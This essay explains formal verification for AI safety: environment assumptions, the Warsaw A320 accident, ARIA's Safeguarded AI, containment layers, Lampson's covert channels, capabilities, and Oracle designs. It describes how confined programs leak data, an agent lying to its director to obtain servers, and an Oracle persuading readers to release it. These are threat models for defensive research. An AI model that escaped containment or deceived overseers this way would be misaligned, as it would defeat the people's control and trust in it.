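*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. This suggests that the car seldom fails, but only while other people drive as they did during the test. If they get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the figure no longer applies. So the test, like a proof, relies on an assumption about the environment. A proof makes this assumption explicit, so a regulator or a rival company can dispute it. A proof also covers every case its premises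 allow, including those no tester thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with later reducing the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably also helped. Still, engineers now use stated assumptions about wind, traffic and soil to calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it, and few people see the complexity of soil as a reason to abandon these calculations.

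### What has to be proved

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) sets out what such a proof has to establish. The paper extends Jackson's account of E, S and R. It describes a project in terms of five artifacts: the environment assumption E (which it calls domain knowledge), the requirement R, the specification S, the program, and the programming platform, which is the equipment that the program runs on and controls.

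The paper's example is a monitor that warns a nurse if a patient's heart stops. The platform includes a sensor that picks up sound from the patient's chest, and a buzzer at the nurses' station. The requirement R is that a nurse receives a warning whenever the heart stops. The specification S is that the buzzer sounds whenever the sound from the chest stays below a certain threshold for a certain time. E contains two facts about the hospital: a stopped heart makes the sound fall below the threshold for that long, and there is always a nurse close enough to hear the buzzer.

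Gunter and colleagues sort the events and states into four groups by which side controls them and whether the other side can observe them.

| | Visible to the other side | Hidden from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by the environment | Sound from the chest | The heartbeat; the nurse |
| Controlled by the system | The buzzer | The program's stored sensor data |

S may mention only the visible column, which is the interface. E and R may also mention the heartbeat and the nurse, but they don't need to mention the stored data.

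The first obligation, *adequacy*, restates Jackson's entailment in terms of traces by requiring that every trace satisfying E and S also satisfy R. Here, if the heart stops, the sound falls (by E), so the buzzer sounds (by S) and a nurse hears it (by E). A separate proof has to show that the program, running on its platform, meets S. People who know hospitals can therefore check the first proof while programmers check the second.

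Adequacy is not enough, because contradictory premises entail anything. Suppose somebody copies the ward's quiet-hours policy, "the buzzer never sounds between midnight and six", into E as if it were a fact. If a patient's heart stops at 3 a.m., S implies that the buzzer sounds and E implies that it doesn't. No trace with a 3 a.m. heart stop can satisfy both, so none can be a counterexample, and the proof of adequacy still succeeds. It would also succeed if R required every patient whose heart stops at 3 a.m. to be cured by morning.

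The second obligation, *consistency*, is that at least one possible trace satisfies E. The faulty description meets this obligation. It would do so even if the same trace also had to satisfy S, because a night on which every heart keeps beating satisfies both.

The third obligation, *relative consistency*, catches the mistake. Let v be the environment's visible behaviour (the chest sounds), h its hidden behaviour (the heart and the nurse), and b the system's visible behaviour (the buzzer). The condition is:

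∀v [ ∃h,b E(h,v,b) ⇒ ( ∃b S(v,b) ∧ ∀b ( S(v,b) ⇒ ∃h E(h,v,b) ) ) ]

For every pattern of chest sounds that E allows, S must allow at least one response, and every response that S allows must be compatible with E. The faulty description allows the chest to fall silent at 3 a.m. S then requires the buzzer to sound, but E rules this out whatever the heart and the nurse are doing, so the condition fails.

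The same condition rules out the program in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that never granted any request and met its specification by making the environment assumption false. That response is incompatible with E, so a specification that allows it does not satisfy relative consistency.

Premises can pass all three tests and still be false. If the only nurse on the ward is helping a patient at the far end of the corridor, the buzzer sounds as specified but nobody comes. The obligations guarantee that the proof uses its premises properly, but someone still has to check whether those premises are true by observing where the nurses are on the ward.

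### The same structure for AI

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) similarly includes the environment in the verification of AI. A verification problem is usually written M ⊨ P, which means that a system M satisfies a property P. For a system that interacts with its surroundings, engineers often add a description of the environment, E, and try to show E, M ⊨ P. In Wing's example, M is a self-driving car with a learned vision component, E describes the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it, and P might be safety.

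For the learned component alone, she proposes a premise D about the data it will receive, including data nobody has seen yet. Requiring P for all possible data would be too strict, since the component only has to work on data that the real world produces. But she notes that this approach may be circular, because the developers may have relied on the same assumptions about unseen data when they built the component. Any mistakes in those assumptions would then carry over into a proof from D. She suggests checking D separately with statistical tests, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

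Dalrymple and colleagues turned this structure into a research programme, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components. The "world model" is an environment model, used to predict the effects of a given output. The "safety specification" states which effects are acceptable, so in Jackson's terms it is usually a requirement R rather than a specification S. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the safety specification relative to the environment model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation.

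They see the environment model as indispensable. Without one, they write, people can verify only how inputs relate to outputs, but they often want to verify how inputs relate to outcomes.

In the formal definition, the environment model takes the current state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of an environment model and a policy, which is a rule the AI uses to choose actions. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

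The dosing example shows the reason for using a set. Suppose a patient tolerates up to 10 mg in total, and a nurse sometimes gives the same dose twice by mistake. Nobody knows the exact error rate, but the hospital is confident that it is at most 2%. The safety specification allows at most a 1% chance of an overdose. If the program prescribes 8 mg, a repeated dose comes to 16 mg, which exceeds the patient's limit. With a single best guess of 0.5% for the error rate, the verifier would approve the prescription. With the whole range from 0 to 2%, it would have to reject the prescription, because the worst case is above 1%. A prescription of 5 mg passes either way, because a double dose is only 10 mg.

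Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to *overapproximate* the environment where feasible, which means including more behaviour in the environment model than is likely in the real environment. Including too much behaviour does not invalidate the proof. If the designers allow for a nurse who gives the dose three times, the proof still holds even if no nurse ever does. But the program then has to stay below 3.4 mg, and some patients may get too little of the drug. If the designers assume that a nurse might give the dose any number of times, the program cannot prescribe any dose.

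They also recommend this approach for human behaviour in general. An environment model that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and probably nobody could understand it. Designers can instead list the things a person might do and require the verifier to show that the system is safe for each one. This doesn't require predicting what anyone will do, but the list has to include what the person actually does.

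Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models from 0 to 5 by how much assurance they would provide. Level 0 has no environment model, and the assumptions remain implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal descriptions, tested against human-written ones. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal descriptions. Level 4 requires a proof that the description is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no environment model, because the safety specification must hold in every possible world, and no AI model can meet that standard where harm is concerned.

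A requirement such as "nobody is harmed" also needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one based on work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have caused a better outcome. Suppose a program prescribes a cream that does nothing for a rash that would have cleared up with the usual treatment. The program has harmed the patient if the default is the usual treatment, but not if the default is no treatment. A proof can use either default, but a person has to choose which. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it to a complex environment model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

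The verifier can check the AI model's outputs one at a time, before they take effect, so nobody has to understand the inside of the model. For example, an AI model might propose a schedule for a power grid, with a proof that the schedule keeps every line below its maximum load if demand stays within a stated range. If the proof is faulty, the schedule doesn't run. A company can also authorise the system for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The time limit shortens the proof and gives the environment less time to change.

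The most attractive feature of the approach is its reliance on a description of the environment, which can be much simpler than a program that acts well in it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a good way of playing it. The comparison is fair for power grids, where people built most of the environment and have plans of it. It is less convincing for a conversation with a distressed teenager, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed environment model. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to describe by arguing that any safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit.

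### Doubt about the premises

If E and S entail R, then R can fail only if E is false or the program violates S. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so:

P(not R) ≤ P(not E) + P(not S)

Suppose the program violates S once in a million runs, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that E is false. The sum is 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001, or about 1 in 100. If programmers make the program a thousand times more reliable, the sum falls only to 0.010000001, so further work on an already reliable program adds almost nothing to the guarantee. If somebody instead spends a week on the ward and halves the chance that E is false, the sum falls to 0.005001.

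The sum is only an upper limit, because R may hold even when E is false. For example, if a lift coasts for 7.9 inches instead of 8, Jackson's assumption is false, but the lift still stops close enough to the floor.

A more serious limitation is that the inequality covers only how often R fails, not how badly. When E is false, the proof gives no bound on the damage. Suppose E states that a drug comes in a solution of 1 mg per millilitre, and the program tells the nurse to give 5 ml. If the pharmacy has switched to a solution of 2 mg per millilitre, the patient gets 10 mg, and if it has switched to 100 mg per millilitre, the patient gets 500 mg. In both cases the program meets S and E is false, so the proof does not distinguish between them.

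"A 1 in 100 chance that E is false" can also mean two things. E may be false at one hospital in every hundred, perhaps because that hospital uses the stronger solution. Or the designers may be 99% sure of a fact that is the same everywhere, such as how the drug affects the kidneys. The inequality gives the same result in both cases, but a company with a hundred hospitals should expect E to be false at one of them in the first case, and faces a 1% chance that E is false at all of them in the second.

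A proof's guarantee also weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an environment model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps in that model, the probability that it is safe in the real world for those steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. An AI agent that acts every few seconds would reach 10,000 steps within a day.

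The proposed remedy is to keep checking E while the system runs. A monitor checks whether events stay within what the environment model allows. If they don't, control passes to a simpler backup system whose proof relies on weaker assumptions. A backup is needed because switching the system off may be dangerous, for example if it is driving a car. If E is false in 1 run in 100, the monitor detects this in time in nine cases out of ten, and the backup always works, then E's contribution to the sum falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. But a monitor can only check what its sensors report. It might detect that the chest sensor has come loose, but it would not detect that the nurse has gone to another ward unless somebody had given it a way to do so.

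### The Warsaw accident

In the 1993 landing at Warsaw, a real program met S while E was false, though the details differ a little from the usual short accounts. The rule that Kästner describes, which required either weight on the landing gear or fast-spinning wheels, controlled the ground spoilers of the Airbus A320. These wing panels reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. The stricter rule for reverse thrust required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing-gear legs, enough to compress its shock absorber, and spinning wheels could not substitute for that load.

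In Jackson's terms, R is the requirement that reverse thrust must never come on in flight and must come on promptly when the aircraft has landed and the pilot asks for it. S is the rule about the two legs. E is the assumption that nothing compresses both shock absorbers in flight and that the aircraft's weight soon compresses both after a landing.

Pilots who landed earlier had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. They also banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, while the wings were still carrying much of the weight. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the touchdown was very light, and the left leg did not compress enough for the computer to treat it as a landing. This delayed the spoilers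 and reverse thrust by about nine seconds, during which the aircraft travelled another 755 metres.

The wheel brakes took about four seconds longer because they could not work until the wheels were turning fast enough, and the wheels were sliding on a layer of rainwater. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an earth bank 90 metres further on, and caught fire. One pilot and one of the 64 passengers died. *The 1993 Warsaw Accident*, which diagrams the causes, attributes the passenger's death to smoke. He had lost consciousness, and nobody noticed during the evacuation.

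The software met S throughout. The first part of E was true, and reverse thrust never came on in the air. The second part of E was false for nine seconds, so the second part of R failed. The meaning of R is also debatable here, because it isn't obvious that an aircraft with one leg lightly on the runway has landed. Anyone attempting a proof would have had to settle this first, and might have noticed the danger while doing so.

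Leyman (1996) complained in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that internet discussions of aircraft accidents seldom included numbers, which made it impossible to judge whether the effects under discussion were important. Data from the flight recorder allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. The ground speed was 154 knots when the left leg compressed and 72 knots at the end of the runway, 1,275 metres later, so the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.9 metres per second each second. If it had slowed at that rate from the moment the right gear touched, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end of the runway.

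But the same calculation also suggests other causes. When the left leg compressed, the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots. Without it, the ground speed would have been 136 knots, and even with the nine-second delay the aircraft would have stopped almost exactly at the end of the runway. The tailwind limit was 10 knots. The crew had an instrument that showed the wind but did not act on its reading, and they could have abandoned the landing and tried again. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and listed the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. They also noted that the control tower's wind data were out of date, that the tyres were worn, and that the published description of the airport did not mention the earth bank.

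Several of these had the same cause. A weather front crossing the airport brought the rain, the tailwind and the wind shear that led the crew to fly faster. A designer who had estimated the probability of each separately and multiplied the results would have greatly underestimated the chance of them occurring together. The inequality above doesn't assume that failures are independent, but it requires a figure for P(not E), and people often get such figures by multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent.

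According to a University of Bielefeld page, Mellor thought it was often a mistake to ask whether such a fault lies in software or hardware. Engineers could have changed the program's rule or altered the switch on the landing gear so that it closed under a lighter load. Altering the switch would have made the environment fit the assumption better. Either repair would have made braking start earlier after a light touchdown, but a lower threshold also provides less protection against reverse thrust in flight, so the designers would have had to repeat the proof of the first part of R.

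### The programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams were to work on quantitative guarantees. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, each proof the programme aims to produce would show that a controller, combined with an environment model, satisfies its specification, which is almost the same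 form as Jackson's entailment.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part that would have paid a dedicated team to develop AI for this work because general-purpose AI was improving so fast that he expected it to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency put the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted the programme's applications towards cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, and one aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

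Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. The original plan depended on countries agreeing that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and Ammann judges that such an agreement has become less likely to arrive in time. So the programme turned away from physical effects because of timing and politics, not because anyone found that the proofs were impossible. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

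As a result, the most impressive recent demonstrations concern programs more than their effects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that the software around an AI agent enforces its rules whatever action the agent requests. The proof does not cover what happens outside that software. Ammann cites an older American project in which verified software, including seL4, ran on real vehicles and withstood sustained attack by testers. One of the vehicles was a helicopter with people on board.

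Proofs about physical effects exist too, but for narrower systems. Engineers in Munich built an automatic landing system for an unmanned aircraft and proved that its logic for the last moments before touchdown keeps the rate of descent acceptable, as long as the relevant uncertainties stay within limits calculated beforehand. This is an effect property with a stated E. The system landed the aircraft on its maiden flight. In one of ARIA's projects on physical systems, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical descriptions of how that supply works. ARIA says the team is now building and testing AI systems with industrial partners.

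Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions. The inequality leads to the same conclusion, because only P(not E) remains as P(not S) approaches zero. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people audit assumptions by showing them edge cases and hidden premises. Formally reliable environment models are still hard to build, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn such models from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse and with a measured error. This error could provide a value for P(not E), at least while conditions stay similar to those in which the agent learned.

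## The view that effects can be limited by limiting what the program may do

A hospital that worries about an AI model running a drug pump too fast can leave the pump unconnected, so that only a nurse can set it. "The AI model sends no commands to the pump" is a condition on the interface. To conclude that the model never changes the pump's speed, engineers need to assume only that it has no other way of reaching the pump. They don't need to work out what every speed would do to every patient. But the hospital loses whatever it hoped to gain by connecting the pump.

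The strategy is to make the specification S stricter so that the environment assumption E can be weaker and hold in more environments. The remaining assumptions are then mostly about cables, passwords and software, which engineers can inspect, and less about how patients or markets behave.

### Acquiring no resources

Suppose a university laboratory gives an AI agent survey data to analyse and lets it rent servers. The laboratory wants the agent to acquire only resources that its task requires. Software cannot check what a task requires, so the laboratory first has to replace that requirement with a definite rule. It decides that merchants may charge the agent's account at most €500 in total, and that the agent may obtain no other money, accounts or computers.

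Next, the staff list the ways an agent could obtain such things. They turn each one into a *typed action*, a request of a fixed kind with fields that accept only certain values. They put a *containment layer* between the AI model and the outside world. This layer is ordinary software that allows, changes or refuses each requested action.

| Route to resources | Typed action | Rule in the containment layer |
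|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting | Pay a named merchant up to a stated limit | Pass while all the limits add up to €500 or less |
| Opening an account | Register with a named service | Refuse |
| Using other computers | Run a program on a named machine | Pass only for servers the agent has rented |
| Asking somebody | Send a text to a named person | Pass only for the laboratory's director |

A programmer can prove that the layer follows these rules, because they are artifact properties of the layer. But to conclude that the agent acquires nothing else, the programmer needs a further assumption for each row.

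*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out these assumptions for payments. In this system, an agent must attach to every action a machine-checkable proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. Software called the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct. The Airlock pays through a provider that issues, for example, single-use virtual cards with a spending limit, and it records each limit in a ledger before requesting the card.

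For card j, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit on the card, and a the amount that merchants have charged to it. If all goes well, then for every card:

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

The total charged across all cards is never greater than the ledger's total. So if the Airlock keeps the ledger's total at or below €500, merchants cannot charge more than €500. Suppose the agent obtains a card for €300 and another for €150. The ledger's total is then €450, and the Airlock refuses a third card for €60, even if the first merchant charged only €220. This rule leaves some of the budget unused, but a rule that counted only receipts would be unsafe, because the agent could obtain two €400 cards before either receipt arrived.

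The inequality depends on two assumptions. One is that only the Airlock's own routines request cards, and that they always write the ledger entry first and never lower or remove it. Programmers can prove most of this from the code, and the rest depends on who holds the account's credentials. The other is that the provider never lets charges on a card, including fees, exceed the card's limit, and never accepts a charge without a card. If the provider tolerates a 5% excess, the ledger has to record €315 for a €300 card. A provider can promise in writing to respect the limits, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agreement to answer for failures is no substitute for evidence that the provider respects them.

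Rented servers keep costing money until they are shut down, so the paper's rule includes the cost of running them during shutdown. It requires that b + rh ≤ B, where b is the bill so far, r is the servers' cost per hour, h is the most hours shutdown can take and B is the budget. With €440 spent, servers at €10 an hour and a two-hour shutdown, the total is €460, which is allowed. Renting more servers and raising the rate to €40 an hour would bring the total to €520, so the Airlock would block the rental.

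The argument fails if the agent knows the account's password and can pay without the Airlock. Describing such payments as things that could happen at any moment would not repair it, because overspending could then occur during any action. No action would have a valid proof, and the Airlock would have to refuse everything. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore keep the credentials and the ledger out of the agent's reach, typically by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. The argument then covers any agent in the sandbox, including a malicious one.

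The other rows of the laboratory's table also depend on assumptions. A program on a rented server could open accounts or make payments itself, unless the server has no connection to the outside. The director might read a message from the agent and decide to give it another €5,000. No rule about who may receive the agent's messages can prevent this, and if the laboratory stops the agent from sending messages, it can no longer ask what a column in the survey means. The staff also have to assume that their list of routes is complete.

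Some requirements can't be enforced this way even when the list is complete. According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that can only release or refuse an action can enforce only requirements whose violation shows in the trace so far. It can enforce "never spend more than €500" but not "eventually give back every rented server", because the agent might still give the servers back later. Whether an action is authorised also often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance, so such a monitor must err towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. *Kairos* proposes holding some actions back and deciding on them later.

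The laboratory could also ask the director to approve unusual purchases. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor with a verified core that uses up each approval before the action runs. The monitor checks that an approval exists, but the laboratory must also assume that the director has good judgement.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s many people shared a single large computer, and they sometimes wanted to run programs that they did not trust. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program belonging to somebody else. The service may do its job badly, but then the customer has the wrong results as evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, the customer will generally never know. Lampson calls the task of preventing this the *confinement problem*, and lists ways in which the data could get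 out:

- The service remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next uses it.
- It writes the data into a permanent file that belongs to its owner, or into a temporary file that the owner can read.
- It sends a message to one of its owner's programs.
- It encodes the data in the bill, of which the owner gets a copy.
- It opens and closes files in a pattern that another program can detect, because the computer does not let one program write a file while another reads it.
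- It varies how hard it works the computer, and another program notices the changes in speed.

Lampson's first rule, *total isolation*, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is enough if the program also keeps no memory between uses, but it is impractical, because even reading a file means calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine. He therefore adds *transitivity*, which requires that any program a confined program calls be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. In the laboratory, for example, forbidding an agent to open accounts would be pointless if it could send requests to a second agent that can open them. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

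He sorts the routes into three groups. *Storage channels*, such as the file-locking trick, are places where the service can write and an unconfined program can read. *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information to the owner but can carry more. *Covert channels*, such as the load on the system, are not meant to carry information at all.

Lampson proposed that the customer determine the bill and the system load in advance. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service may refuse the job. The supervisor makes the program's effect on the system match what the customer specified, slowing the program down if necessary. Since this may take substantial resources, a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much information such a channel can carry. Lampson thought that the possible channels were "certainly not infinite",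 but doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

Confinement is harder to achieve than a spending limit. If the laboratory's agent signals through the system load, the signal costs nothing unless somebody outside notices it and spends money as a result, but if the survey data are confidential, the signal itself is harmful. A containment layer with a small leak may therefore still be good enough to enforce a budget, while keeping the data secret requires separate proofs about the flow of information.

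Lampson also remarks that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that others can impose when it runs. A containment layer likewise constrains an AI model from outside. If the layer keeps the model from buying servers, that does not show that the model would refrain if it had a credit card.

### Reference monitors and capabilities

A year before Lampson's note, a panel working for the United States Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share a computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reports that the panel recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the computer must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people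 to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applies these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to analyse completely, because the operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The panel did not think attempts to break in could replace analysis. Every such attempt they knew of had succeeded, and a failed one would have shown only that the testers found no flaw.

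A containment layer is a reference monitor for an AI agent, so it has the same limits. Anderson notes that the reference monitor concept assumes the system can identify its users, guards and locks protect the equipment, communications are secure, and the hardware works.

Another way to restrict a program is to give it only the access it needs to do its job. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a *capability* as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. A program whose only ticket is for one file can use that file but not the network.

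Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply this to AI agents. Their agent acts by writing short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala. Before a program runs, the compiler determines which capabilities each part of it could use, and rejects any program that uses one without declaring it. In one scenario, the agent has to compare contracts and summarise the changes. It receives read access to a database of documents, write access to one output file, a tool for comparing texts, and a language model that has no tools of its own. Capabilities can also expire after one step of the work. If the agent has access to a folder for only that step, the compiler rejects any program that would keep the access for later.

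In their experiments, agents wrote programs of this kind with no significant loss in performance. The guarantee requires that programs cannot forge capabilities. It also requires what Odersky and colleagues call *capability completeness*, which means that capabilities govern every effect relevant to safety, except those the system can contain while the program runs. This second requirement is close to Anderson's condition that the computer always invokes the monitor. Odersky and colleagues also have to trust the compiler, the library that provides the capabilities, and the software that runs the finished program.

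### Containment verification

Royce Moon and Lav Varshney proved in *Containment Verification* that a containment layer enforces its rules. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers write a program along with statements about it that a computer checks. They represented the AI model as a procedure with no code, declared only to return an action of a given type. Since the checker has no other information about the procedure, the proof must cover every action of that type, in any order. The result therefore holds for a helpful AI model, a hostile one, or a random number generator.

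At each step, the layer in state s receives an action a. It produces a *boundary event* e, which is what it lets out into the world, and moves to a new state s′. If it refuses the action, e is an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. For example, it might require that if e is a file read, the file is in the agent's workspace.

The proof uses two descriptions of the layer. The abstract one, M, is a short statement of how a safe layer behaves, and the concrete one, I, follows the layer's actual operation. I *refines* M if the following three conditions hold:

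1. The starting states of I and M match.
2. Whenever I and M are in matching states and I takes a step in response to an action, M can take a step in response to the same action, with a matching event, and end in a matching state.
3. If M's step satisfies the abstract policy, then I's matching step satisfies the concrete policy.

The soundness theorem is that if I refines M, and M satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, then I satisfies its policy at every step, whatever the AI model does. The proof starts with any run of I. By the first condition, M starts in a matching state, and by the second, M can match each step of I using the same actions. The resulting run of M satisfies the abstract policy by assumption, so by the third condition the run of I satisfies the concrete policy.

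They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines, with four kinds of action. Dafny verified that the agent reads files only in its workspace, calls only the tools on a list, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps. If the agent requests a file outside the workspace, the layer emits nothing. Checking each path through the program took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and Dafny then translated the verified code into Python.

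Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which led to a mistake in the specification for one test program. The program read documents from a permitted list, but the template for safety rules had places only for files and tool calls. When the language model could not see the program's code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule about permitted tools restricted the documents. But when it could see the code, it left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be permitted was then satisfied because there were none, and the proof placed no restriction on which documents the program read. This specification passed all three automatic quality checks, including one designed to detect empty specifications.

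Users of a verified layer don't have to trust the AI model, but they do have to trust the policy, the rules that match I to M, Dafny itself, and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into typed actions. They also have to assume what the paper calls *effect exclusivity*, that every external effect available to the agent passes through the layer and appears in the proof as a boundary event. Faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware could break this assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend also putting the layer inside a sandbox. The assumption needs checking on each system. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim of complete coverage after a recount found that only 43 of 59 paths from agent to system passed through a check.

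The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", the layer can meet its policy while the agent does anything the computer allows. If the only actions are reading certain files and calling a calculator, the same theorem rules out nearly every way of acquiring resources.

Moon and Varshney call the guarantee universal. It covers every AI model that could be placed behind the layer, but not how the world responds to the actions the layer permits. They exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from its scope because these depend on what a text means. Suppose the laboratory's agent falsely writes to the director that the analysis will fail without ten more servers, and the director rents them. The layer has only passed a permitted message to a permitted person. The theorem supports the claim that the agent rented no servers,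 but it does not rule out someone else renting them because of what the agent wrote.

### Systems that only answer questions

The narrowest useful interface allows an AI model only to answer questions. People in AI safety call such a system an *Oracle*. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the Oracle has no other way to affect the world, but point out that its answers can still affect the world through the people who read them. As a worst case, they also assume that at least one possible answer would persuade somebody to release the Oracle, that the Oracle can find such an answer, and that it prefers release to anything else.

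Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* may choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Before asking, the readers can decide what they will do after each answer and consider whether both outcomes would be acceptable. Five binary digits allow 32 answers, which a committee could still examine one by one. A page of free text allows far too many. The time of delivery must also be fixed, because a "yes" or "no" that may arrive in any of ten different minutes amounts to 20 possible messages.

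A short list of permitted answers limits the effects an answer can have, but some of those effects can still be harmful. If a doctor asks a program whether a patient can tolerate a drug and acts on a mistaken "yes", the patient could die even though the program can only answer yes or no. The list of treatments in Utah's acne pilot rules out opioids, but a patient could still have an allergic reaction to a cream.

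Safe answers can also become unsafe in combination. Suppose people are confident that any message of 5 binary digits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 digits and another for the last 5. Nobody has examined the 1,024 combinations, and the two Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only if people can check and reward each part before asking for the next. Each Oracle should also maximize only the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a plan over several answers.

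Another difficulty is that an answer can make itself true. If an Oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up the price. The *counterfactual Oracle* addresses this without limiting the length of answers. Usually, the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. If F is the quantity to predict, o the answer, and I equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, a suitable reward is:

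−I × (F − o)²

The Oracle does best by giving the average value of F that it would expect if nobody read the answer. Persuading a reader gains it nothing, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the Oracle has no incentive to change the state of the actual world because that state has no causal influence on the reward.

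Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have made 6, an Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would do best to predict 10.5, which would come true because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict the profit if nobody read its answer, which here is 6. Its error fell to zero on unread answers but not on those people read, because a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8.

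So the users get an accurate answer to a slightly different question. This is useful for warnings, which they hope to prove wrong, but less useful for an investor who wants to know the actual profit. Users can also ask only questions that an automatic system can score. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must be willing to run the trial whenever an erasure occurs. They must not ask a second Oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

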